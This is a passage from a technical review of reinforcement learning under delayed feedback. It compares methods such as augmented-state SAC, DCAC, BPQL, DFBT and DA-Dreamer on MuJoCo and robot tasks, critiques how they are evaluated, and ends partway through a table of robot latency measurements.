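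Anonymity raises the regret bound more when an adversary sets the losses. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) treats this case, and Zimmert and Seldin quote a bound of order √(A Dmax T ln A) from its earlier conference version. The learner must know an upper limit on the delay, Dmax, and the delay again multiplies the number of actions. Ignoring constants, with 100 actions and a fixed delay of 100 rounds, the bound is about 215√T, compared with about 31√T when the learner can match each loss to its action.

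In an MDP, the agent often can't repeat one action in the same state, because the action moves it to another state. It can repeat a whole policy for a block of episodes, but the total reward measures only the policy as a whole. With 20 states and 4 actions, about a trillion policies (4²⁰) assign one fixed action to each state, too many to test one by one. A timestamp on each reward avoids this problem, and a person who gives a late rating could avoid it by naming the action being rated.

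## Simulator experiments on learning from the augmented state

A walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and its actions are motor commands. Both vary continuously, so the agent can't use a table of states and actions and has to learn with neural networks that generalise from situations it has already tried. The augmented state is a longer list of numbers. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant, for example, has 27 numbers in its state and 8 in each action, so with a delay of ten steps its network receives 27 + 10 × 8 = 107 numbers. Any standard learning algorithm can run on this input, which contains everything the agent needs. But learning from it directly becomes slow when the delay is long, and researchers have tried several ways of making it easier.

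### The usual test

Most experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a set of standard control tasks. In HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, the agent learns to move a simulated body forward. In InvertedPendulum, it balances a pole on a cart. *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a delay by putting each new state into a queue and showing the agent the one that entered d steps earlier. Experimenters train each agent for a fixed number of steps, often a million, and repeat the training with different random seeds. They then compare the agent's return, its total reward in an episode, with that of an agent with no delay.

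The usual learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC). It trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow each action. It stores past transitions in a replay memory and reuses them many times. SAC does badly if it ignores the delay. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on four MuJoCo tasks, with eight runs, its return fell to 40% of the undelayed return at a delay of one step and to 5% at four steps.

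A delay of the same number of steps can last much longer in some environments than in others. At the step lengths that Lee and colleagues list, 20 steps last one second in HalfCheetah and Ant but 0.16 seconds in Hopper and Walker2d.

### What a lower score measures

MuJoCo is deterministic, so an agent that knows an old state and its pending actions could compute the current state exactly. Delay therefore doesn't change the optimum, except in the opening steps.

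In Lee and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah, SAC without delay averaged a return of 8,608. At a delay of 20 steps, the best method they tested averaged 4,089. This gap mostly reflects how much harder the delayed task was to learn in a million steps, and missing information explains almost none of it. A ranking of methods from such tests may not hold in an unpredictable environment, where the agent also has to choose well without knowing the current state.

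The undelayed score is also below the optimum. On Ant, three methods averaged between 3,754 and 4,373 with a delay of five steps, while SAC averaged 3,279 without delay. Delay can't raise the optimum if both agents start alike, so the undelayed agent must have been well short of it. These scores are also averages over all of training, so they combine how fast a method learns with how good its final policy is.

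### Updating the stored action lists

Under a delay of five steps, an action's effects first appear in the data five steps later. SAC's usual update uses one actual reward and the critic's own estimate of the rest, so information about these effects has to pass back through several estimates, each with its own error. An update that first added up several actual rewards would be faster, but the stored actions came from older policies, and the critic is meant to estimate the value of the current one.

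Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, solved this with a method that depends on the delay. The states and rewards that arrive in the first few steps of a stored sequence result from actions the agent chose before the sequence began. The algorithm can therefore replace the newer actions in each stored list with those the current policy would choose, and the recorded states and rewards remain valid.

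In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line. Its old policy always went left, and its current policy always goes right. The algorithm changes the newest pending action from "left" to "right" and does the same one step later. It stops before the third step, where the observed position could depend on an action the algorithm has changed. In general, stored step t is usable as long as the total delay at that step is at least t.

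The resulting method is called the delay-correcting actor-critic (DCAC). Using n actual rewards multiplies the error from the critic's estimate by γⁿ. For γ = 0.99 and a constant delay of five steps, that factor is 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the one-step update, so the reduction in error accounts for only a small improvement. The larger benefit is probably that DCAC can take far fewer updates to credit a reward to the action that earned it.

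The 2020 experiments used constant delays of one, three and five steps, with six runs each. DCAC performed slightly better than SAC trained on the same augmented states when the delay was one step, and much better when it was five. Ramstedt and colleagues also tested delays they had recorded on a WiFi link to a flying robot. No method learned Ant under these delays, and on HalfCheetah only DCAC escaped from poor solutions. Newer papers test longer delays, of 20 steps and more.

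*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) handles random delays more simply, by treating every delay as the longest one allowed, so methods for constant delays work unchanged. The experiments use MuJoCo tasks with uniformly distributed delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps, and the baselines include SAC and DCAC. Waiting for the longest delay roughly doubles the average delay when delays are uniform, but the increase can be much larger on a real network. In the WiFi recordings, a few messages took up to a second, or 50 steps of 20 milliseconds. Ramstedt and colleagues could cap the delay at 80 milliseconds because newer messages almost always arrived before the slower ones.

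### Training the critic on states that arrive later

The actor has to choose without seeing the present state, but the critic is needed only during training, by which time the late states have arrived. In 2023, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Belief Projection-Based Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, used this to build a critic that takes ordinary states. Their method, BPQL, approximates the value of an action in an augmented state by

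Q(x, a) ≈ Σ b(z | x) Q_β(z, a),

where Q_β is the critic and z is a possible present state. The algorithm never has to compute the belief. It waits until the true state s_t arrives, stores it with the augmented state x_t that the agent had at the time, and trains Q_β(s_t, a_t) towards

r_t + γ Q_β(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),

leaving out a term that SAC adds to encourage varied actions. Here the delayed actor chooses a_{t+1} from x_{t+1}. Over many samples, the true states occur with the probabilities in the belief.

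Because the delayed actor makes the next choice, the critic learns the value of an action to a delayed agent. It can learn, for example, that calling an unseen coin succeeds only half the time, which the averaging rule of Agarwal and Aggarwal doesn't account for. The critic still gives two augmented states the same value if they produce the same belief, even if the next observation will reveal more in one than in the other. This can't matter in a deterministic simulator, where the agent could already work out the current state.

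In five runs of a million steps each, BPQL earned 8,100 on HalfCheetah at a delay of three steps and 5,888 at nine. SAC on the full augmented state fell from 6,054 to 1,297 between the same delays, and Kim and colleagues found that giving it a larger critic network made little difference. On InvertedPendulum, SAC on the augmented state earned the maximum of 1,000 at delays of six and nine steps, slightly more than BPQL. Each step of delay adds one number to the input on InvertedPendulum and six on HalfCheetah.

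Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the critic's and the actor's inputs. The table gives their average returns over constant delays of 4, 8 and 12 steps, as a percentage of SAC's return without delay.

| Actor's input | Critic's input | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Last observed state | Last observed state | 1% |
| Last observed state and pending actions | Last observed state and pending actions | 39% |
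| Last observed state | True state | 51% |
| Last observed state and pending actions | True state | 76% |

Giving the critic true states helped more than giving the actor and critic the pending actions, and the best agent had both. Adding actions older than the delay hurt performance. With a one-step delay, an agent given its last action scored 100%, while one given its last twelve actions scored 61%.

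### Learning a task with a shorter delay

A critic that uses only the present state does not account for when the agent will receive more information. As a compromise, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, propose learning values for a shorter delay. Once the late states have arrived, the agent can reconstruct the augmented state it would have had under any shorter delay. In a task with a delay of ten steps, it might learn values for a delay of five and use those to judge its actions. With four possible actions, the shorter task has 1,024 action lists instead of about a million.

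The paper on auxiliary short delays describes BPQL as the special case of its method in which the shorter delay is zero. The match isn't exact, because the method takes its auxiliary values from a separate policy that acts under the shorter delay. These values can be too high for the agent being trained, because that policy gets its information sooner than the agent does.

In Wu and colleagues' small examples with a delay of ten steps, auxiliary delays of zero and five both sped up learning when transitions were deterministic. When transitions were random, an auxiliary delay of five improved on learning from the full augmented state, but an auxiliary delay of zero did worse. They found no simple pattern in which auxiliary delay works best, so a user has to choose it by trial and error.

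The paper's argument that this saves data uses a formula for Q-learning in which the number of augmented states and actions appears only inside a logarithm. For 100 states and four actions, going from ten steps to five reduces that logarithm by a factor of about 1.5. The paper instead gives a factor of A⁵, which is 1,024 here. That factor follows only if each sample in the formula stands for one sample of every augmented state and action.

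### Merging augmented states that mean the same thing

Suppose a robot's position changes by its action plus random noise, and its observations arrive one step late. If the robot was last seen at −0.2 with a pending action of 0.3, or at 0 with a pending action of 0.1, it is now probably near 0.1. Both augmented states give the same belief about its current position, so the agent can treat them as one. Lee and colleagues call learning with merged states "delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning".

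The paper proves that merging augmented states with the same belief about the present state loses nothing if transitions are deterministic. Each augmented state then corresponds to one present state, so merging reduces the S × A^d augmented states to at most S, and the merged problem is the undelayed MDP. With random transitions, two augmented states with the same belief can lead to different beliefs later, and the paper gives only a bound on the loss. Merging still loses nothing when the delay is one step, because the next observation is the present state, and the belief already gives its distribution.

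In continuous tasks, an algorithm first has to learn which augmented states to merge. Lee and colleagues built a version that does this, but it needed more training to match a simpler version, and the difference grew with the delay. The simpler version, practical D²HPG, skips merging by assuming that transitions are deterministic. It trains an undelayed actor and critic on states after they arrive, then trains the delayed actor to match the average and spread of the undelayed actor's actions. It also trains the delayed actor with BPQL. The main experiments therefore test learning from an undelayed policy more than merging.

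The table shows returns at a delay of 20 steps, averaged over five runs of a million steps each. VDPO, an earlier method, also learns an undelayed policy and then trains the delayed actor to copy it.

| Task | SAC, no delay | SAC on augmented state | VDPO | BPQL | D²HPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,279 | 697 | 2,420 | 2,070 | 2,694 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,608 | 111 | 2,342 | 2,861 | 4,089 |
| Hopper | 2,435 | 299 | 1,360 | 1,527 | 1,819 |
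| Walker2d | 3,306 | 347 | 795 | 847 | 1,152 |
| Humanoid | 3,228 | 341 | 791 | 1,198 | 1,830 |
| InvertedPendulum | 964 | 341 | 19 | 568 | 637 |

D²HPG had a higher return than BPQL on all six tasks, as it did at delays of 5 and 10 steps, but its return on Walker2d was only about a third of the undelayed return. At those shorter delays, D²HPG had the highest return on four tasks, and VDPO had the highest on Ant and Walker2d. SAC without the pending actions and SAC with a predicted state did worse than D²HPG on every task at every delay. The comparison leaves out DCAC and auxiliary delays, so it doesn't show how those methods rank against D²HPG.

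D²HPG performed poorly at much longer delays. Lee and colleagues compared it with DFBT, which forecasts the unseen states, on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for SAC without delay, D²HPG scored between 0.08 and 0.19 at 128 steps, and DFBT scored between 0.20 and 0.41. On Walker2d, D²HPG was already far behind at 32 steps, scoring 0.21 to DFBT's 0.64. Lee and colleagues took DFBT's scores from the DFBT paper but had to run SAC themselves to get the reference level, so small differences in this comparison mean little.

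### Hindsight without a longer input

Some robots have little room for extra memory or computation while they run. López and Cruz tested how much states that arrive late can help when the actor sees only the last observed state. Their hindsight critics receive both that old state and the true current state, which the algorithm fills in after the episode. The actor can't compute the current state even in a deterministic simulator, because its input doesn't include its pending actions. Some of its performance loss may therefore be unavoidable.

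The experiments used DelayBench, a suite of eight control tasks, with delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. For each task and delay, 20 agents were trained and each was tested in 20 episodes. The score is the area under a curve of return against delay. An agent would score 0 if it matched a random policy and 1 if it matched the best single episode of any algorithm at every delay up to 16 steps.

Hindsight critics scored highest on four tasks, PPO on three and DDPG on one. PPO and DDPG are standard algorithms that ignore the delay. Hindsight critics scored much higher than SAC on Pendulum (0.63 compared with 0.18) and HalfCheetah (0.24 compared with 0.03), but they stayed below 0.05 on four tasks. On three of those, InvertedPendulum, Hopper and Walker2d, PPO scored between about 0.10 and 0.22. Adding the pending actions to the actor's input raised the hindsight critics' HalfCheetah score to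 0.41, compared with 0.19 for SAC with the same input.

One result conflicts with the 2023 experiments. SAC with pending actions scored only 0.02 on InvertedPendulum, meaning its return collapsed after very little delay. Kim and colleagues found a perfect return with a nine-step delay and the same kind of input. The two papers use different versions of the task, and differences in training time or opening actions may also matter. Comparing scores across papers is unwise when a result can change this much.

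### Adding randomness to the simulator

Experimenters can add noise so that the agent can no longer compute the present state exactly. A lower return then doesn't necessarily show the effect of the delay, because noise hurts an undelayed agent too. When Wang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the transitions, SAC without delay fell to 33% of its noise-free return. Their method, at a delay of 12 steps, achieved 80% of that reduced return. With eight times as much noise, SAC without delay fell to 11% of its noise-free return, and their method achieved 98% of that. The higher percentage doesn't show that the method is more robust under heavier noise, because the noise had left little return for the delay to reduce.

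Lee and colleagues added noise to the motor commands at a delay of ten steps and compared each method's return with its own noise-free return. With noise at 10% of the largest command, D²HPG kept 65% to 84% of its noise-free return, and BPQL kept 69% to 89%. Multiplying these shares by the noise-free returns puts BPQL ahead on three of the five tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid). D²HPG's lead at this delay therefore depends partly on the simulator being nearly deterministic. The test has no undelayed agent under the same noise, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to delay.

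Yao and colleagues varied both the randomness and the delay in four smaller tasks, with 100,000 training steps. An agent that learned from the augmented state did well on a simple task of keeping a car on a stormy road. In a pole-balancing task, it did well with little noise but much worse at the highest noise level. In two navigation tasks, Frozen Lake and Puddle World, it did worse than both methods that used a model to predict the present state. They report results for only the best four of five trained agents, which makes all the methods look somewhat more reliable than they are.

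None of these experiments computes the delayed optimum. Computing it would separate the value lost to missing information from the value lost to the difficulty of learning. Exact planning would be practical on small tasks such as Frozen Lake, where 64 states, four actions and a delay of five steps give 64 × 4⁵ = 65,536 augmented states.

### How the opening steps can distort a comparison

With a delay of d steps, the experimenter must supply the first d actions before the delayed agent can act on any observation. Liotet calls the resulting change in return the delay initialisation shift. This shift gives Liotet's accelerating agent an unearned advantage, which is even larger if the return includes rewards from the opening steps.

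The shift can also make the task harder. At a delay of 25 steps on InvertedPendulum, a second passes before the agent can respond to the pole, which may already have fallen. Kim and colleagues prevented this by letting a trained policy choose the first 25 actions. Their result therefore shows only that the agent could keep a balanced pole upright, not that it could have coped with the usual start. In their other tests, the opening actions were random or did nothing. Liotet and Lee and colleagues use random actions.

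Late actions make the start of an episode harder to set up, because the agent has to fill its action queue before the first step. Sintes and colleagues found that standard algorithms learn less well with late actions than with late observations, although the best achievable result is the same. They attribute the gap partly to the start of the episode and partly to errors in crediting rewards to actions. To avoid these problems, they trained with late observations and then used the finished policy with late actions. This worked without further training in Multiwalker, where several simulated walkers have to coordinate.

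An experimenter can remove the shift by giving the undelayed agent the same d opening actions and counting both agents' rewards from the moment they take control. Twenty opening steps are only 2% of a 1,000-step episode, but a fall during those steps can end the episode.

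## Simulator experiments on predicting the current state

An agent can also handle delay by predicting the state it can't yet see. It learns a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Starting from the last observed state, it runs the model once for each pending action, in order, and acts as if the final prediction were the current state. The policy's input therefore stays the same size at any delay. Because the MuJoCo simulator is deterministic, experiments in it mainly test how accurate a learned model can be and how much its errors matter.

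### How prediction errors compound

Every prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, so errors carry over. Suppose a pole is falling and the model overestimates its tilt by a further 5% at each step. The predicted tilt is about 63% too large after ten steps (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and about 165% too large after 20, so an agent that acts on the 20-step prediction will push much too hard.

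Other systems are more forgiving. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives a bound that covers both cases. If each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and one step multiplies an existing error by at most L, the error after d steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(d−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the formula never gives more than 0.1, however long the delay. With L = 1, it gives 0.1 at ten steps and 1.28 at 128. With L = 1.1, it gives 0.16 at ten steps and about 20,000 at 128, which is too large to be useful. The paper describes the growth as exponential, but the formula grows exponentially only when L is above 1.

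### Step-by-step prediction compared with the augmented state

Lee and colleagues ran both approaches on the same tasks, with the same constant delays and a million training steps. Their predictor was Derman and colleagues' method, adapted to continuous tasks. The table compares its returns with those of SAC on the augmented state.

| Task | Prediction, 5 steps | Augmented, 5 steps | Prediction, 20 steps | Augmented, 20 steps |
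|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,094 | 882 | 818 | 697 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,753 | 2,131 | 553 | 111 |
| Hopper | 1,537 | 2,231 | 596 | 299 |
| Walker2d | 859 | 1,265 | 103 | 347 |
| Humanoid | 506 | 629 | 407 | 341 |
| InvertedPendulum | 926 | 936 | 68 | 341 |

With a delay of five steps, prediction had a higher return than the augmented agent only on Ant. With a delay of 20 steps, it was ahead on four tasks, because the longer input hurt the augmented agent more than compounding errors hurt the predictor. But BPQL, which acts on the augmented state and trains its critic on true states, beat the predictor on every task at every delay. So plain SAC's poor performance on a long input is not a good reason to prefer prediction.

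A single predicted state also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. Delay-aware trajectory sampling (DATS), a method from 2021, trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state. It starts many simulated copies of the robot, called particles, from the last observed state and runs them through the pending actions. The states they reach approximate the belief. The agent then continues the simulation with different plans, takes the first action of the plan with the best average result, and plans again at the next step. A robot that might be at a door or at the top of a staircase would have particles in both places, so its planning would account for a possible fall. Liotet and colleagues note that extending the predictions beyond the present also improves the estimates of value. Each particle still moves one predicted step at a time,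 so its errors can compound.

### Forecasting all the missing states at once

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* tries to avoid this with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In the method, called DFBT, the network takes the last observed state and the pending actions and predicts all the missing states together, so no forecast is the input to another. SAC then learns a policy on the forecast states, and its critic adds up eight actual rewards before using an estimate of the later ones.

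The paper's bound for DFBT replaces the growing sum with a single error term. The delay doesn't appear in the formula, but the error term is the largest error over all the forecasts, and forecasting 100 steps ahead is usually harder than forecasting one. The theorem therefore shows only that direct forecasting has the better guarantee if its error is smaller than the accumulated error. In tests on recorded runs of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, DFBT's error was lower than that of the step-by-step methods and grew more slowly with the delay.

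The table shows returns at constant delays, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and SAC without delay scores 1. D-Dreamer, a 2024 method, predicts step by step within a learned summary of the past. All three prediction methods were trained on the same recorded data, and each was run five times.

| Task | Delay | DATS | D-Dreamer | DFBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
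| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Most of DFBT's advantage over DATS and D-Dreamer comes from the direct forecast. A version whose critic used one actual reward instead of eight still scored far ahead of both, with 0.40, 0.60 and 0.57 on the three tasks at 32 steps.

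DFBT, which forecasts the current state directly, takes about 4 milliseconds per decision at any delay. As the delay grows from 8 to 128 steps, the time per decision rises from 1 to 15 milliseconds for DATS and from 2 to 27 milliseconds for D-Dreamer. Direct forecasting is therefore slower than these two methods at short delays but faster at long ones.

DFBT's scores depend heavily on recorded data from D4RL, a public collection of robot runs without delay. The network learns to forecast from these recordings before it controls a delayed robot. When it had to learn its forecasts during the delayed task instead, DFBT's scores at 32 steps fell to 0.11 on HalfCheetah, 0.10 on Hopper and 0.09 on Walker2d. BPQL, which the paper doesn't describe as using recorded data, scored 0.40, 0.89 and 0.37. At 128 steps, DFBT with recorded data beat BPQL, which scored no more than 0.08 on any of the three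 tasks, but BPQL apparently had no undelayed recordings to learn from. Where such recordings exist, further training during the task can help, and it raised DFBT's score on Walker2d at 32 steps from 0.64 to 0.96.

A second advantage may come from the network's input, which, as the paper describes it, includes the reward for each step since the last observed state. In the usual model, those rewards arrive with the late states, so the agent wouldn't have them yet. HalfCheetah's reward depends mostly on its forward speed, so the agent could use prompt rewards to estimate its current speed.

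### Copying an expert without predicting the state

DIDA, the imitation method of Liotet and colleagues, learns to map the augmented state to the action an undelayed expert would take, without first predicting the current state. If the learner trained only on situations the expert gets into, a small mistake could lead it into one it had no examples for, and more mistakes would follow. DIDA therefore lets the expert control the robot only in the first round. After that, the learner is in control, and the expert labels each true state with the action it would have chosen. The learner trains on the labels from the last ten rounds. Training takes place in an environment without delay, such as a simulator, where the algorithm can construct the augmented states itself.

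Liotet and colleagues tested DIDA at a delay of five steps, with ten runs per task. On the MuJoCo tasks Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Reacher and Swimmer, DIDA learned faster than the other methods and came close to its final return within 500,000 steps, including the steps used to train the expert. On Pendulum, SAC on the augmented state learned faster. The MuJoCo comparison may favor DIDA, because Liotet and colleagues updated SAC only once every 50 steps on those tasks to save time, but at every step on Pendulum. They also left out DCAC, which ran more than 50 times slower than DIDA.

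The opening actions lowered some scores and raised others. On HalfCheetah, they left the robot head-down when the delayed agent took over, and DIDA scored well below the expert. On Swimmer, they may have given the robot some speed, and DIDA scored slightly above the expert.

DIDA can also handle a delay shorter than one step. In a currency-trading test, the agent chose once a minute whether to buy euros, sell them or hold no position, and its orders took effect ten seconds late. Liotet and colleagues trained two experts on data from 2016 and 2017, chose the best version of each imitator on 2018 data, and tested on 2019. The delayed agents made a profit after paying the difference between buying and selling prices. In the first part of 2019, the delayed policy did better than the expert it had copied. Liotet and colleagues suggest this happened because copying reduced the expert's overfitting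 to its training years.

### Waiting for the longest delay

The conservative agent in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* makes random delays constant by using each state exactly Dmax steps after it occurred. The agent must know Dmax and the order in which the states occurred, but not how late each one was. Agents that instead used states in the order they arrived learned less well, and their performance dropped further as the delays became more random.

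A conservative agent's returns should match those of an ordinary agent under a constant delay of Dmax. With BPQL, the returns were mostly close. On Ant with a Dmax of 20 steps, the conservative agent scored 1,977 and the ordinary agent 2,079. The gap was larger on HalfCheetah, at 3,727 and 3,063, which shows how much averages over five runs can vary.

The paper also tested step-by-step prediction with the same random delays. With a Dmax of 20, the conservative agent had a higher return than the predictor on five of the six tasks. The predictor's return was 1,378 on HalfCheetah and 370 on Humanoid, where the conservative agent's was 1,144. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the predictor's return was 934 and the conservative agent's was 567. DCAC, which learns from the augmented state without waiting, did worse than the predictor on all six tasks at this Dmax, although it had done better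 on Walker2d and Humanoid when Dmax was 5 or 10.

The loss from waiting depends on what the other agents may do with states that arrive early. In the paper's model, an agent must use every state in order and can move on by at most one state per step. Once one state arrives 20 steps late, every later state is at least 20 steps old when the agent uses it. With delays spread evenly from 1 to 20, this happens after about 20 states on average, so waiting causes almost no loss under this rule. An agent that could skip to the newest state would lose more by waiting. The predictor may have skipped states this way in practice, because its return of 934 on InvertedPendulum is far above the 68 that Lee and colleagues report for a constant delay of 20 steps. Differences between the two implementations could also explain the gap.

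Some methods would clearly gain from waiting. In *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*, BPQL scored 0.87 on Hopper at a constant delay of eight steps but only 0.20 when delays varied between one and eight. It could have kept its 0.87 by holding back each observation until it was eight steps old. DFBT scored 0.86 under the random delays, far above BPQL's reported score but about the same as a BPQL agent that waited. DFBT could also have benefited from waiting at longer delays, since it scored 0.43 on Hopper when delays varied between 1 and 32 steps and 0.68 when they were always 32.

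### Observations that arrive out of order

If every observation shows the full state, an agent can use the newest one and ignore older ones that arrive after it. But a single camera image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so an older image may still help after a newer one has arrived. Karamzade and colleagues give the example of a hidden feature that depends on whether the agent has seen an odd or even number of 1s. If one observation is missing, odd and even are equally likely. When the missing observation arrives, the agent needs the others to work out the answer, and it can't recover them from a summary that recorded only the 50–50 odds.

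The DA-Dreamer method builds on DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that can simulate what happens next. The model summarises the past in a list of learned numbers called a latent state. If the observation for a step has arrived, the model updates the latent state using the action and the observation. If not, it predicts the next latent state from the action alone.

Suppose the observations from steps 1 to 4, 6 and 7 have arrived, but the one from step 5 is missing. The agent keeps the latent state from step 4, predicts step 5, and then corrects its prediction with the observations from steps 6 and 7. When the observation from step 5 arrives, the agent goes back to the latent state from step 4 and recomputes the rest. It never has to store more than Dmax observations, but longer delays require more recomputation, and errors can still accumulate over the predicted steps.

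At the end of each episode, the algorithm waits for all the observations to arrive and trains the world model on the complete, ordered record. It then trains the policy on trajectories generated by the world model. No new observations arrive during these trajectories, so the training conditions don't quite match those in real use.

Karamzade and colleagues compared DA-Dreamer with DCAC, with the best method of Wang and colleagues, and with Stack-Dreamer, a version of DreamerV3 that treats whatever has arrived as ordinary input. Each agent trained for a million steps in each of five runs. The table gives returns for delays spread evenly from 0 to 20 steps.

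| Task | DCAC | Wang and colleagues | Stack-Dreamer | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |
| HumanoidStandup | 139,807 | 118,457 | 101,241 | 195,611 |
| Reacher | −6.6 | −7.2 | −6.7 | −7.1 |
| Swimmer | 34 | 118 | 348 | 350 |

The DA-Dreamer paper states that its method consistently outperforms those built for delayed MDPs, but Wang and colleagues' method did much better on HalfCheetah, and Stack-Dreamer did much better on Hopper. With delays of up to ten steps, DA-Dreamer was ahead on HalfCheetah but still behind on Hopper. The Swimmer results reveal little about how to handle delay, because both versions of Dreamer did equally well and the two SAC-based methods did badly. The clearest evidence for the filtering comes from the three tasks where DA-Dreamer beat Stack-Dreamer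 by a wide margin: HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup.

DA-Dreamer also coped best when the delays changed after training. Agents trained with delays of 0 to 20 steps were then tested with delays of 0 to 10 or 10 to 20. DA-Dreamer's return rose with the shorter delays and held steady with the longer ones, while DCAC and Stack-Dreamer gained little from the shorter delays. An agent trained without delay could also use the same filtering when it first met delays of up to ten steps. Compared with an agent trained with delay, its return was close on Humanoid (1,809 against 1,854) but much lower on HalfCheetah (2,642 against 4,985).

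The camera tests used four robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with episodes of only 50 steps. With delays close to 20 steps, DA-Dreamer pressed a button behind a wall in 91% of episodes and reached a target in all of them. An agent that acted on the latest available image succeeded in 12% of episodes on the button task and 25% on the target task. Both agents almost always closed a drawer. When delays were at most five steps, the simpler agent did slightly better at the button task (99% compared with 90%). A third agent, which paused until a new image arrived, failed on nearly everything except closing the drawer with short delays. These tests didn't include a method that learns from the augmented state, so they show only that prediction beats two simple workarounds.

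### Prediction when the world is noisy

Apart from the currency-trading test, which used historical exchange rates, the results so far come from simulators without added noise. Karamzade and colleagues also added random noise to HalfCheetah's motor commands, with delays of up to ten steps. Even the lowest noise level was severe, with a standard deviation of about 45% of the largest command. Without noise, DA-Dreamer scored 4,985 and Wang and colleagues' method scored 4,189. At the lowest noise level, DA-Dreamer fell to 3,400 and the other method to 3,539. DA-Dreamer was slightly behind at the next two levels and ahead at the two highest, where it scored 1,093 and 588. DCAC scored lower than both at every level. Neither this test nor Lee and colleagues' noise test included an undelayed agent for comparison.

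On the button task, noise seems to have mattered more than delay. DA-Dreamer succeeded in 91% of episodes with delays of about 20 steps and no noise, but in only 49% with delays of about 10 steps and noisy commands. The agent that used the latest image succeeded in 47% of the noisy episodes, so prediction lost nearly all of its advantage.

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* includes a much milder test, in which noise occurs with probability 0.001 at each step. At a delay of 128 steps, only about 12% of forecasts span a noisy step. DFBT's score fell from 0.41 without noise to 0.35 with it on HalfCheetah, from 0.20 to 0.13 on Hopper, and from 0.40 to 0.30 on Walker2d. It still outscored the methods that learn from the augmented state, but it again had undelayed recordings to learn from.

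### Learning which parts of the state affect each other

Two papers from 2026 add causal structure to the model. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalDreamer, which divides each observation into parts, such as positions and velocities, and learns how strongly each part influences the others. It also learns how much weight to give each of the last few actions when it predicts the next state. On eight simulated control tasks with observation delays of one to five steps, it generally learned faster and reached higher returns than DreamerV3, SAC and a causal world model called CWM.

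None of those three methods was designed for delay, and CausalDreamer was already slightly ahead of DreamerV3 on most tasks without delay. The test draws a new delay at every step and shows the agent the state from that many steps ago. As a result, about 24% of the time the agent sees an older state than the one it saw at the previous step, and the paper doesn't mention a timestamp that would let the agent detect this. A comparison with DA-Dreamer, which relies on timestamps, would show how much timestamps help.

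The other method estimates the delays themselves. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DECHRL*, study grid worlds in which an action's effect appears after a random number of steps. In one, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, the agent has to collect materials such as wood. The algorithm learns which variables affect which others, estimates a separate distribution of delays for each effect, and uses both to choose its next subgoal. It doesn't need undelayed data or advance knowledge of the delay distribution. Zhao and colleagues report that it outperformed the comparison methods at maximum delays of four and eight steps. A simplified version, which groups delays into blocks of four steps, still worked on the Minecraft task when delays could reach 30 steps. The method assumes that the agent observes every relevant variable and that the state divides into separate parts, each with a few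 clear causes, which is easier to arrange in a grid world than on a robot.

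## Evidence from robots and other systems that run in real time

In the simulator experiments, the researchers usually chose the delay, and the simulated world waited while the agent computed its next action. A physical robot's delay comes from its sensors, network and computer. As *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) points out, the real world does not pause while the robot computes. Liotet cites tests on a real robot in which the two main obstacles to learning were delay and the choice of which commands the agent could give.

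### Delays measured on real machines

Ramstedt and colleagues, who recorded the WiFi delays of a flying robot, also explain how to measure such delays with timestamps. The agent stamps each action with the time it started computing that action. With each observation, the robot sends back the stamp of the last action it applied, so the agent can measure the total delay using only its own clock. Splitting the total into observation delay and action delay requires the agent's and robot's clocks to be synchronized.

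On such a link, a pending action may never take effect, because the robot ignores any action that arrives after a newer one. Knowing the length of each delay helps the agent work out which of its recent actions took effect. The agent also discards observations that arrive after newer ones. The robot can send its running total of reward with each observation so that the rewards from discarded observations aren't lost. The learning experiments combined the recorded delays with simulated physics.

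Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured the delay on two-armed robots controlled by π0.5, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The table gives averages over 50 calls to the network, which ran on a separate computer with a wired connection.

| Source of delay | Fixed robot (ms) | Mobile robot (ms) |
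|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 97.4 | 96.9 |
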